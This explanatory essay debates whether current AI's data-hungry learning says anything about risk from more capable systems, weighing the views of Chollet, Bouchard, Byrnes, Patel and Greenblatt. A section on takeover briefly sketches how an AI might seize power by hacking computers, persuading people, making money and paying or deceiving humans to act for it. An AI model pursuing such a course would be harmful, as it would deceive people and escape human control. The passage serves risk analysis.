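# Does the poor sample efficiency of current AI say anything about the risk from more capable systems?

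## What sample efficiency is and why it enters arguments about risk

A learner is more sample-efficient the less data it needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers also call this data efficiency, and they call the amount of data needed sample complexity. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while a frontier language model, one of the most capable of its time, trains on tens of trillions. Samuel Knoche (2026) sets out these contrasts in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* and notes that people who accept them disagree about what the contrasts mean for the danger from AI.

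### Task, level and starting point

To call one learner more sample-efficient than another means little until one knows at what. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used a definition that makes the missing terms explicit:

sample efficiency (task, score, algorithm) = 1 / (samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task)

An algorithm that needs twice as many samples to reach the same score is half as sample-efficient. Dorner applied this measure to published results on video games and simulated robots, and found that the rate of improvement depended on the target score. On a standard set of 57 Atari games, the efficiency of the best methods doubled about every 11 months when the target was the score of DQN, a well-known system from 2015, and every 18 months when it was the score of C51, a stronger system. For simulated robots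 controlled from images, efficiency doubled about every five months on average.

The formula leaves out what the learner already knew, which is the largest omission when comparing people with machines. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers copied part of an older model into it before training it on about 12 trillion units of text. Depending on the starting point, it is correct to count only those 12 trillion units as its data requirement or to add everything that went into the older model. Similarly, the teenage driver's experience can be counted as a few dozen hours of practice, or as those hours plus sixteen years of seeing, moving and riding in cars.

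### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Text enters a model as tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average of four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, per token.

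Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage by far, in which the model learns to predict text or other data. The training procedure compares the model's prediction of the next token in a passage with the actual token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this trillions of times. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same parameters using a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of data, such as worked answers to questions. Developers often add pairs of better and worse answers to teach the model to favour the better kind. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

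Most companies keep the quantities private, but the chip maker AMD published them for a small model with 16 billion parameters. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in full.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, mathematics, code, science | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Continued pretraining | Selected technical texts and long documents | About half a trillion tokens, counting three parallel runs |
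| Fine-tuning on worked answers | Questions with full solutions | About 2.9 million examples |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Instructions that a program can check | 29,800 prompts, about 717,000 attempts |

After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, but it can still learn a task from examples or instructions in the prompt. This ability is called in-context learning, a term that comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3. The researchers put as many demonstrations in the prompt as would fit, typically 10 to 100, and found that larger models made better use of them. They described pretraining as a slow outer loop that changes the parameters, and in-context learning as an inner loop that runs while the model reads a prompt and leaves the parameters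 unchanged.

### Total and marginal comparisons

People who say that machines need more data than humans may mean either of two ratios. The total comparison divides all the data a model was trained on by all the data a person received while growing up. The interviewer and essayist Dwarkesh Patel makes this comparison in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He estimates that a person receives about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood and that a frontier model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions, which gives a ratio between fifty thousand and a few million.

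The marginal comparison is between the extra data an already trained model needs to learn one new skill and what an educated person needs. Patel thinks models do badly here too. He says each professional skill that developers add to a model takes hundreds of human experts, who write examples and grading rules. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, he says, while reinforcement learning generates hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task.

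If evolution gave people a head start, that might explain a poor total ratio, but it would not obviously explain a poor marginal ratio, where a model that has already read most of the public internet needs so much more than a person does to learn one further thing. The marginal ratio also depends heavily on how the model learns. A few dozen demonstrations in a prompt may be enough for one task, while another needs a full training run. Even for reinforcement learning, Patel's range is only a rough guide, because the AMD figures work out at about 24 attempts per prompt.

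### Data, practice and computation

"Data" can refer to several quantities, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. Someone has to collect real-world data, such as text people wrote, miles cars drove, or problems teachers set. The learner generates practice attempts for itself. Computation is the number of arithmetic operations all of this takes.

An experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, shows how the three differ. They took a small model whose pretraining had emphasized mathematics and applied reinforcement learning with a single mathematics problem. Its score on a standard test of 500 mathematics problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of about 1,200 problems that included this one produced the same score.

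If one counts only the problems collected, this sample efficiency is very high. But the model attempted that one problem 1,024 times at every step for well over a thousand steps, or more than a million times in total. The problem was also easy, and the model could usually solve it before training began. With some of the other problems the researchers tried, most of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected format. A variant that rewarded varied output, but not correct answers, raised the score by 27 points. These results fit a suggestion that *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports from other work, that this kind of training may mostly activate abilities the model already has from pretraining. The model's sample efficiency therefore depends on whether one counts only the single example, the million-plus attempts at it, or also the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

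Games show the difference between collected data and practice most clearly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, generates its own training games, so it never runs short of data. Other systems practise inside a world model, which is a learned simulator of an environment. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, explains that a method without a world model uses each sample once and discards it, while a method that builds one can keep drawing on the model, provided its predictions are good. Whether such practice should count when measuring sample efficiency is disputed. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in a reply to Knoche that AlphaZero's 40 million games against itself remain an important fact about it, even if only a hundred of them had needed a real board. An engineer with plenty of computers and little data would care about the hundred, but Byrnes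 has a good case for using the 40 million when comparing AlphaZero with a human player.

A system that needs a lot of data does not necessarily take long to train. DQN learned from 200 million frames of each Atari game over nine and a half days. Four years later, as Dorner records, MuZero processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours, because its developers ran the games on many fast chips at once. Nobody can speed up a robot arm or a clinical trial in that way, so poor sample efficiency slows training most when the data must come from real-world processes like these.

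### What a learner brings with it

A prior is what a learner assumes, or finds easy to learn, before it sees the data. Mohri's *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets* proves a standard result in learning theory that can be used to quantify a prior's value.

Suppose a learner must discover a hidden rule that sorts items into two groups. It starts with a list of candidate rules, sees some correctly sorted items, and picks any rule that fits them all. Write H for the list and |H| for the number of rules on it. Let ε (epsilon) be the share of new items the learner may get wrong, and δ (delta) the chance we accept that an unlucky draw of examples misleads it into doing worse than that. If ln is the natural logarithm, then this number of examples, m, is enough:

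m ≥ (1/ε) (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

A bad rule, one that errs on more than a share ε of items, fits a single random example with probability below 1 − ε and fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The list has |H| rules, so the chance that at least one bad rule fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

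Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so that the learner should be right on at least nine items in ten, with 95% confidence. If it starts with 2^1000 candidate rules, about 6,960 examples are enough. If it starts with 2^20, roughly a million, about 170 are enough. Both learners follow the same procedure and reach the same standard, so the forty-fold difference comes entirely from the second having fewer rules to consider. An observer who saw only the training might well credit the difference to a better learning method.

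The formula gives a number of examples that is sufficient if the true rule is on the list, no example is mislabelled, and the examples are independent draws from the same source as the later test items. If the true rule is not on the list, there is no guarantee, however short the list is. The number can also be far larger than necessary. Ten yes-or-no features allow only 1,024 distinct items, which can be sorted into two groups in 2^1024 ways. For a learner that rules out none of those ways, and so in effect has no prior, the formula gives over 7,000 examples. With thirty features, it gives more than seven billion. The formula also doesn't account for computation, and searching a long list for a rule that fits may take far longer than collecting the examples.

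Real neural networks can represent an enormous range of rules, including useless ones, rather than a short list. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that they generalise well because they favour simple solutions without excluding the others. The textbook formula can be adapted to this case by replacing the number of rules with the inverse of the prior probability given to a rule. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that this gives the original formula when every rule is equally probable. A learner that keeps all 2^1000 rules open but gives the true one a prior probability of one in 2^20 is therefore also safe with about 170 examples. This cannot settle how much of the human advantage comes from such a prior and how much from a better way of learning.

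### The connection to risk

The amount of data an AI system needs affects who can build it and what it can do. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) distinguishes an access effect, in which more people can reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which those who already have data get more out of it. The paper's example of misuse is deepfakes, which are synthetic videos of real people. It notes that a method requiring thousands of hours of footage would do little harm, but a system at the time could work from as few as 32 frames. The paper does not conclude that better data efficiency always makes the world more dangerous, because defenders benefit from it too.

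The larger argument is about systems that could do most kinds of work with little human help. Such a system would face situations for which nobody had prepared training data, and it might fail in them if it needed thousands of examples to learn. But as Patel points out, a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of uses, so a system that learns inefficiently may still be very capable. It might even help with AI research. Some researchers expect that to lead to a software intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, accelerating progress driven by AI systems improving AI software, with little growth in hardware.

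Two questions remain. Could a new method or more computation close the gap? If not, which dangers would the gap prevent, and which could still come from systems that need as much data to learn as today's do?

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks AI's poor sample efficiency is a sign that human-level AI is not close, because nobody knows how to fix it. Byrnes believes that a much better learning method is yet to be discovered, and he guesses that a human-level system could then train from scratch on something like a single consumer gaming chip. Knoche thinks that most of the gap between AI and people comes from unfair comparisons, and that AI can become dangerous while remaining less sample-efficient than people.

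## The view that data hunger keeps dangerous AI distant

Some people expect dangerous AI to be far off because they define intelligence as the ability to learn new things quickly. By that definition, a system that needs thousands of times more experience than a person is far from intelligent, even if it passes many exams.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

An influential version of that definition comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires skills across a range of tasks. His full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. Its core, for one task, is a ratio:

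skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty reflects how much of what later situations demand was missing from training. Dorner's measure of sample efficiency has only the number of samples in the denominator. Chollet adds priors to the denominator, so a system gets no credit for an answer its designers built in.

Chollet wanted such a measure because developers can make a system skilled at a task just by giving it enough training data. For example, a program could store every situation it has met in a video game along with a good move, then respond to each new situation with the move saved for the most similar one. With unlimited practice games it could play well, but it would have learned nothing it could use outside that game. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were conceptually similar to this program. When a person plays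 strong chess, we can infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a machine that plays equally well, because it may have used a method that works only for chess.

On this view, learning more skills does not make a system generally intelligent, however many it learns. In Patel's interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), Chollet argued that there are infinitely many possible skills and the world changes every day, so a system trained on millions of tasks has still seen almost none of what it might face. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he said that large-scale pretraining had stopped improving true generalisation.

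Chollet does not present his definition of intelligence as the only correct one, and the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. For questions of risk, whether a system counts as intelligent matters less than Chollet's concession in his paper that skill at a task is the right thing to measure when the task is itself the goal. In the interview with Patel he added that memorisation can automate almost anything, provided the work does not change. A system could therefore score low on Chollet's measure and still do great damage, so anyone who argues from the definition to safety needs a further premise.

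### Bouchard's argument

Yarrow Bouchard supplied that premise in a series of posts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) reserves the term for a system that at least equals people in data efficiency, reliability, adaptability to new problems and the capacity for original ideas. Bouchard holds that only such a system could plausibly automate all human labour or take over the world by cunning, so the gravest dangers are distant if AGI in this sense is distant.

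Bouchard's *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) illustrates the size of the gap with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated recordings of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years before it reached the game's top league. Bouchard compares it with an imaginary professional who has played sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years of practice. Even this player would have learned more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar.

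AlphaStar generated the 60,000 years of practice itself. It started from recordings of 971,000 human games, which Bouchard estimates at about 18.5 years of continuous play. That is less than the imaginary professional's total but far more than real professionals have played. A gap therefore remains on either count, but its size depends heavily on which count Bouchard uses.

AlphaStar's win rate later levelled off, and some top players suspected that its opponents, a small group who played it repeatedly, had learned how to beat it. Bouchard offers this as an anecdote. On this account, the machine has the advantage in a five-game match played in one sitting, but the human would have it over a hundred games in a month, because the human keeps learning between games.

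The usual answer to such ratios is to give the machine more data and more computation. Bouchard gives five reasons why this will not work:

- Electricity is limited. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as developers already had would take five times the world's yearly electricity supply and a million data centres.
- Models cannot learn from video nearly as well as they learn from text, and more computation does not fix this.
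- Many skills have no large body of data behind them. Privacy keeps therapists from recording their sessions, and negotiators work behind closed doors.
- Most work changes, and a system that needs thousands of new examples after every change will always be behind.
- Models barely go beyond their training even where text is plentiful and nothing changes. In all the trillions of tokens that language models had produced, Bouchard wrote, there was not one correct and new idea in any scientific or technical field.

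Two weeks later, Bouchard restated the argument as six unsolved research problems: data efficiency, planning at several levels of detail, learning continually after deployment, learning from video, generalising beyond the training data, and reliability. In Bouchard's view, more scale will solve none of them, and each needs a discovery whose timing nobody can predict. Bouchard also rejected the idea that AI could make these discoveries itself, telling a critic that an AI able to do research would first need advances so fundamental that something like AGI would already be at hand. Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand, and perhaps under one in ten thousand.

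### How developers add skills to a model

Dwarkesh Patel, who does not share Bouchard's conclusion, gives good evidence that models still learned inefficiently in 2026. His essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes how a frontier model learns a professional skill. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct attempt only if the model sometimes makes one. It may never make one when the work is unfamiliar, so developers must first show it how experts do the job.

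That is why each skill takes hundreds of experts. The job advertisements are strikingly narrow. Some are for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, others for lawyers who can draft realistic securities filings. Companies that supply this training material earn billions of dollars a year.

In Chollet's terms, developers are adding skills one at a time. Patel suspects that models have improved in recent years mainly because their data became broader and better, with little gain in how efficiently they learn from it. He points out that openly available models trail the best private ones by only about four months, and argues that rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers but cannot copy training tricks that way. The short gap is only suggestive evidence for his view, since training tricks also spread through published papers and researchers who change employers.

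Patel nevertheless thinks these methods can automate much white-collar work, because most of what an accountant or analyst does is common enough to train for in advance, and a model is used widely enough to repay the cost of training it. He is more doubtful about jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He leaves open whether inefficient learners could automate AI research and so discover a more efficient way of learning.

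### What the results of 2026 changed

Several of Bouchard's statements about language models were out of date within a year. The claim that no model had produced a correct new idea is now false. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* describes a proof that an OpenAI model found on its own, and METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) lists the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem, among those solved with AI that year. Bouchard had rated independent new ideas among the strongest evidence that could change the forecast, but had also said that success limited to mathematics would matter mainly to mathematics, much as AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, mattered in its own field.

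The October post also expressed doubt that models would improve quickly at agentic tasks, which involve many steps on a computer, because no dataset of such work compares in size with the text of the internet. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day, and Claude writes 80% of the code at Anthropic, its developer. The lack of an internet-sized dataset did not stop this progress, because developers could let models practise on tasks that a program checks.

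In December 2025, Bouchard's *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* argued that more reinforcement learning could not feasibly deliver even one more jump like those between earlier GPT generations. Ord's arithmetic may be right, but models improved greatly in the following year. Either reinforcement learning could deliver more than Bouchard thought, or the progress came from other sources, such as better data and algorithms. The post also said that generative AI was not profitable, including for the businesses that buy it. Anthropic's revenue has since risen steeply, as 80,000 Hours notes, but this does not show whether its customers profit.

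Bouchard's claim about learning has held up better. None of these results required a model to master a new field from a handful of examples, and in June 2026 Patel still saw no clear progress toward that ability. Models still needed enormous amounts of data, but they did things Bouchard had expected this need to prevent.

A defender of Bouchard can reply that mathematics and programming are special, because a program can often check the answer, which lets developers generate almost unlimited practice. Chollet had always said that training would succeed in a world one can describe exactly in advance. The reply is fair, but it narrows the argument to work such as psychotherapy or negotiation, where examples are scarce and developers can't use a program to check how good an attempt is.

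### From "unsolved" to "far off"

It is hard to predict when AGI will arrive from a list of unsolved problems. Bouchard partly agrees, and does not object to people saying they have no idea when it will come. But having no idea does not fit well with a 0.1% chance of AGI within seven years. If the chance were the same every year, that would mean an average wait of about 7,000 years.

The six problems are a better basis for a low probability. If researchers must solve all six, each has a 32% chance of being solved within seven years, and solving one doesn't help solve the others, the chance of solving all six in that time is 0.32^6, or about 0.1%. Someone could therefore think each problem is fairly tractable and still arrive at Bouchard's forecast.

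However, multiplying the probabilities works only if the problems are independent, and data efficiency, generalisation and continual learning look like closely related weaknesses. A method that learned well from few examples would probably help with all three. If the six problems were really only two, a 32% chance for each would give an overall chance of about 10%, a hundred times higher.

Surveys of experts support Bouchard's claim about scaling more than the one about timing. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which surveyed 475 AI experts. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question did not cover how soon a different approach might succeed.

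In a reply to Bouchard's November post, a forecaster at the Forecasting Research Institute described a later survey that did cover timing. Experts and experienced forecasters gave a median chance of 23% to a scenario in which AI systems can compete with the best human minds by the end of 2030. The forecaster's own estimate was about 2 or 3%, far below that median but still at least twenty times Bouchard's figure.

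Even people who follow AI closely have recently underestimated its progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster recalls predicting in January the length of the software tasks that models could complete by the end of the year. By early March, the prediction already looked too cautious. Progress on software tasks may not carry over to data efficiency, but the episode is a reason to distrust very confident forecasts of what AI will not do.

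### Whether a takeover needs a human-like learner

Even if efficient learning is decades away, Bouchard's conclusion about danger depends on the premise that AI couldn't take over the world without it. This conflates what AI would need to automate all labour with what it would need to seize power. Automating all labour would require competence at every job, including the ones that leave no records. But to seize power, AI might need to excel at only a few things, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and making money, and it could pay or deceive people into doing the rest.

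Bouchard's emphasis on change suggests a good reply. A takeover would be a contest against opponents who adapt, in unprecedented circumstances, and there are no examples of successful takeovers to train on. A system that relied on rehearsed moves might do well at first and then start losing, as players suspected of AlphaStar.

But by Bouchard's own account, a short match favours the machine. If an attack on computer networks or power grids succeeded within hours, the defenders would not have many chances to learn from it. How much adaptation a takeover requires therefore depends on how long it lasts and how many chances the defenders get, and there is little evidence about either.

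Catastrophes short of a takeover require less of an AI system. A system that helps someone build a weapon needs skill in one field, which developers may be able to train in advance, and the person using it can supply some of the flexibility it lacks.

Bouchard's conclusion could also fail if AI becomes able to do AI research while it still learns inefficiently. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that when AI first matches people at AI research, it will still generalise less well and learn less efficiently than they do, but will make up for this with more copies and faster thinking. Bouchard considers that impossible, because research is one of the most changeable occupations. If Bouchard is wrong about this, such AI systems could start work on the six problems, and the time human researchers would need to solve them would no longer indicate how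 far off dangerous AI is.

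## The view that a better learning method could arrive suddenly

Steven Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that language models lack something fundamental and that nobody yet knows how to add it, but he finds this alarming. He thinks the missing piece is a learning method that every human brain already uses. Once researchers work it out, he expects AI to go from looking unimportant to outclassing people at almost everything within about two years, on hardware that tens of thousands of groups could afford.

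This view combines three separate claims: that a much better learning method exists, that it is cheap, and that it will arrive with little warning. The brain is good evidence that such a method exists, weaker evidence about its cost, and very little evidence about how much warning there would be.

### The brain as an existence proof

People can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without help from another intelligent species. When Byrnes set out his case at length in 2025, language models could do parts of that work, but they needed people to assign the tasks and keep the project on course. He expects language models to keep needing people for this, however much computation and engineering developers add.

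Human brains manage such projects, so some learning method must be capable of them. Byrnes locates it mainly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers of neurons each. He thinks these units start out more or less random and learn almost everything they know. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do. Anyone with a correct and complete theory could run it as a program that sees, talks and does science. Existing simulations can do far less, so Byrnes infers that nobody has found the method. He also expects it to be fairly simple, because the genome has only about 25,000 genes to specify the whole body, and because people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain that evolved on the savannah.

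Some critics doubt that the cortex does anything very different from a language model. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, points to experiments in which activity in the brain's language areas resembles activity inside language models, and concludes that the two perform mostly the same computations. Byrnes answered by imagining scientists who know only simple neural networks and have never thought of convolutional ones, which reuse the same feature detectors across a whole image. If the visual cortex were a convolutional network, these scientists would still find many resemblances between it and their simple networks. The main sign that they had the wrong method would be a puzzling difference in sample efficiency.

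Byrnes thinks the practical difference is between already knowing how to do something and figuring it out. A person can learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours. Byrnes expects that today's developers who wanted an AI to run a restaurant would collect files from people who have run restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for practice. A brain-like AI would start running one and learn as it went.

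Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepted that this difference is real but expected it to matter little for how fast AI takes off. He argued that once AI systems can do development work, they can gather the data and build the simulations themselves. He suggested that people would do the same if one person's training could be copied into thousands of others. Byrnes replied that such data is often slow or expensive to collect, and sometimes does not exist. Their disagreement therefore matters most for work that AI systems cannot practise beforehand.

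### From synapses to a gaming card

Byrnes derived his hardware figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He started from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which estimates how many signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second

Byrnes thinks the evidence favours the lower end of both ranges, which reduces the estimate to between 10^13 and 10^14 operations per second. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations per signal, and Byrnes takes 1, partly because one account of what synapses contribute involves only simple logic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card at the time, performs 8.3 × 10^13 operations per second.

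Byrnes considers even this upper bound generous, because it is roughly the computing power needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Someone who understood the brain's method could write it directly for a chip, and Byrnes guesses that this would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 100, though he says he is giving no justification for the number. He put a 75% chance on one gaming PC being enough to run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years refining it. For what Byrnes regards as an easier target, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was 3 × 10^17 operations per second, which is about 3,000 times his upper bound.

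That figure is for running the system. For training, Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. At 10^14 operations per second, twenty years comes to about 6 × 10^22 operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took 2 × 10^25. By 2025 Byrnes was guessing that training with the new method would take a thousandth as many operations as GPT-4, or 2 × 10^22.

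At the speed he gives for the RTX 4090, a run of that size would take more than seven years. Less precise arithmetic can make the card at most about ten times faster, which would cut the time to around eight months. Byrnes says that training on a single card might take many months. He expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks, so the gaming card is better read as an indication of scale.

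In his reply to Knoche, Byrnes said that sample efficiency is not his main reason for expecting low hardware requirements, and that he relies more on estimates of how much computation the brain does. Sample efficiency does not affect his estimate for running a trained system. But his estimate for training multiplies the brain's speed by the length of a human upbringing, which assumes that the machine needs no more experience than a person. Byrnes stated this assumption in an earlier essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, where he wrote that a brain-like method should have brain-like sample efficiency. If the first working version needed a hundred times as much experience as a person, training it would take a hundred times as much computation as he estimates, even if he were right about the brain's speed.

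Memory is another weak point. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, more than the RTX 4090's 24, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. He says his overall estimate had enough margin to allow for the change.

Cannell objects that the amount of stored information is the wrong thing to count. The brain spreads its information over 10^14 synapses so that it can use the information efficiently. A graphics card would have to fetch data for all those connections from memory, at about 10^14 bytes per second. One card manages 10^12, so Cannell concludes that running one brain would take about 100 cards. He has estimated that training would take around 1,000. Byrnes answers that most memories lie dormant at any moment, which is why people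 need reminding of things, so a program need not fetch them all. Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly after reading an early version of the criticism. Even on Cannell's figures, the hardware would be tiny compared with the data centres that train frontier models.

### Why nobody has found it yet

In a 2020 report that considered the same kind of calculation, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra objected that if human-level AI were so cheap, someone should have built it by now. She estimated the computation in a human upbringing at 10^24 operations, which would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and assumed that a machine would need about a thousand times more. Even at the larger figure, there was a substantial chance that some rich company could already have succeeded, and none had. She gave the approach a weight of 5%. Byrnes replied that money doesn't help a company that doesn't know the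 method.

He concedes that such a profitable invention rarely appears many years later than it could have, though his exceptions include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that carried a million-dollar prize and was still unsolved when he wrote. He argues that a solution can take generations to find and still turn out to be simple.

The falling price of computation also makes past failures to find a better method less informative. One commenter told Byrnes that 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 by 2025. Many researchers can now afford to test ideas at that scale, which few could a decade earlier. This doesn't show that anyone is close, and Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new method would take another 5 to 25 years.

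### From first results to superintelligence

Byrnes guesses that getting from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. By superintelligence, he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He contrasts his estimate with the forecast *AI 2027*, which by his account puts the research needed at millions of person-years. He thinks the transition would take two years at most, and he does not rule out a single training run that reaches both stages in the same week.

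Language models learn by imitating human text, which brings them close to human performance early but, Byrnes thinks, makes it hard for them to go much further. In his view, a brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. Because language models already do so much, a new method would attract little money or attention until it could do something they cannot, and most of the difficulty would come before then. Byrnes thinks any obstacle serious enough to stop the system short of superintelligence would have stopped it by that point. Developers could then make the system larger, run it faster and copy it.

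Greenblatt considers this too abrupt. In his view, researchers will have an inefficient version of the new method before an efficient one. The early version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts, but developers with large data centres could still use it. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone would use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He does not assume that a simple core idea would make the work quick, since the essentials of language models can be explained in about 30 pages, yet the models took many years to develop.

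Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with imitation of human text, so that it becomes useful sooner and improves more gradually. Byrnes thinks adding imitation would hinder understanding, because a system trained to imitate learns to repeat a remark it doesn't understand, whereas a person would ask what it means. He thinks the result would be no better than a language model.

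The two also drew different lessons from Go. Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that those earlier programs played reasonably well, so the comparison suggests that language models will automate a good deal of human work before a better method that uses enormous computing resources overtakes them. He estimated that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from a skilled human level to far beyond the best players. Developers with spare data centres could supply that quickly, but someone training on a few chips could not.

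The history of language models fits Greenblatt's picture better. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), also by Byrnes, collects three estimates of algorithmic progress, and in all of them the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains to innovations whose savings grow with the size of the training run. Most of the other innovations the researchers tested saved little computation, less than a factor of ten combined. Neither source offers a precedent for a method that needs a thousand times less computation and works on a handful of chips. Byrnes replies that this long series of improvements comes from language models' dependence on data and computation, which a brain-like system would not share. He may be right, but then his figure of 30 person-years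 depends on his picture of the cortex alone.

His earlier essay was also more cautious about time. He thought there was more than a 25% chance that industrial-scale training would follow within ten years of the basic insight. This is compatible with the two-year forecast, because the ten years start with the insight and the two years start when the method first looks important. But if most of the work happens between those points, people who follow the right obscure papers could have years of warning, and everyone else almost none.

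### Whether language models get there first

Byrnes's scenario also assumes that language models will not reach superintelligence themselves. By early 2026, AI agents were writing software well enough that he reworded this claim. In the *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he said he had been wrong to predict a "plateau", because models keep improving in many ways. He added that their abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. But he still expects that they won't be able to keep building new ideas on top of new ideas indefinitely.

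Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore and no new training data. Humanity began in much the same position and invented language, mathematics and science, but he thinks the models would not. They could hold a new idea in the prompt, but its space is limited. If they retrained themselves on their own conclusions, he expects they would lock in their mistakes and gradually get worse. He says sample efficiency is only part of the difference between humans and these models, because the mathematicians who invented a new field had no examples of it to learn from.

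Language models might discover the better learning method themselves. Byrnes expected them to remain only useful research tools, like search engines and programming libraries. His expectation looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025, now that AI has helped to solve open mathematical problems such as the Jacobian conjecture. A proof is easier to check than a theory of the cortex, but Byrnes had compared the search for the new method to the search for a proof.

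Byrnes adds that he would not much care if language models found the new method, because he worries about what happens afterwards. But whether they find it matters a great deal for his claim about warning. AI that could make such a discovery would already have changed research and much of the economy, so superintelligence would not arrive in the world he expects, one much like today's. Superintelligence would also probably appear first at a company with large data centres, although the last step might then go even faster.

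Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* assumes for the sake of argument that language models cannot become dangerously capable, and concludes that the danger is still close. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has already taken to arrive, the longer the expected further wait. In its simplest form, if the last breakthrough was n years ago, the chance of another within t years is t / (n + t). The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so the chance of an advance as important as that reaches 25% in a little over five years.

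This is a reasonable answer to anyone who treats the need for a new method as proof of a long delay. But it is a rough guide at best, because it counts any breakthrough of a certain size, and the next one might not improve learning from few examples. The essay also predicts that companies would apply their existing computing power to a new method and that progress would continue from where language models had stopped, at about the same rate, without a sudden jump.

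### Whether control of computing power would still work

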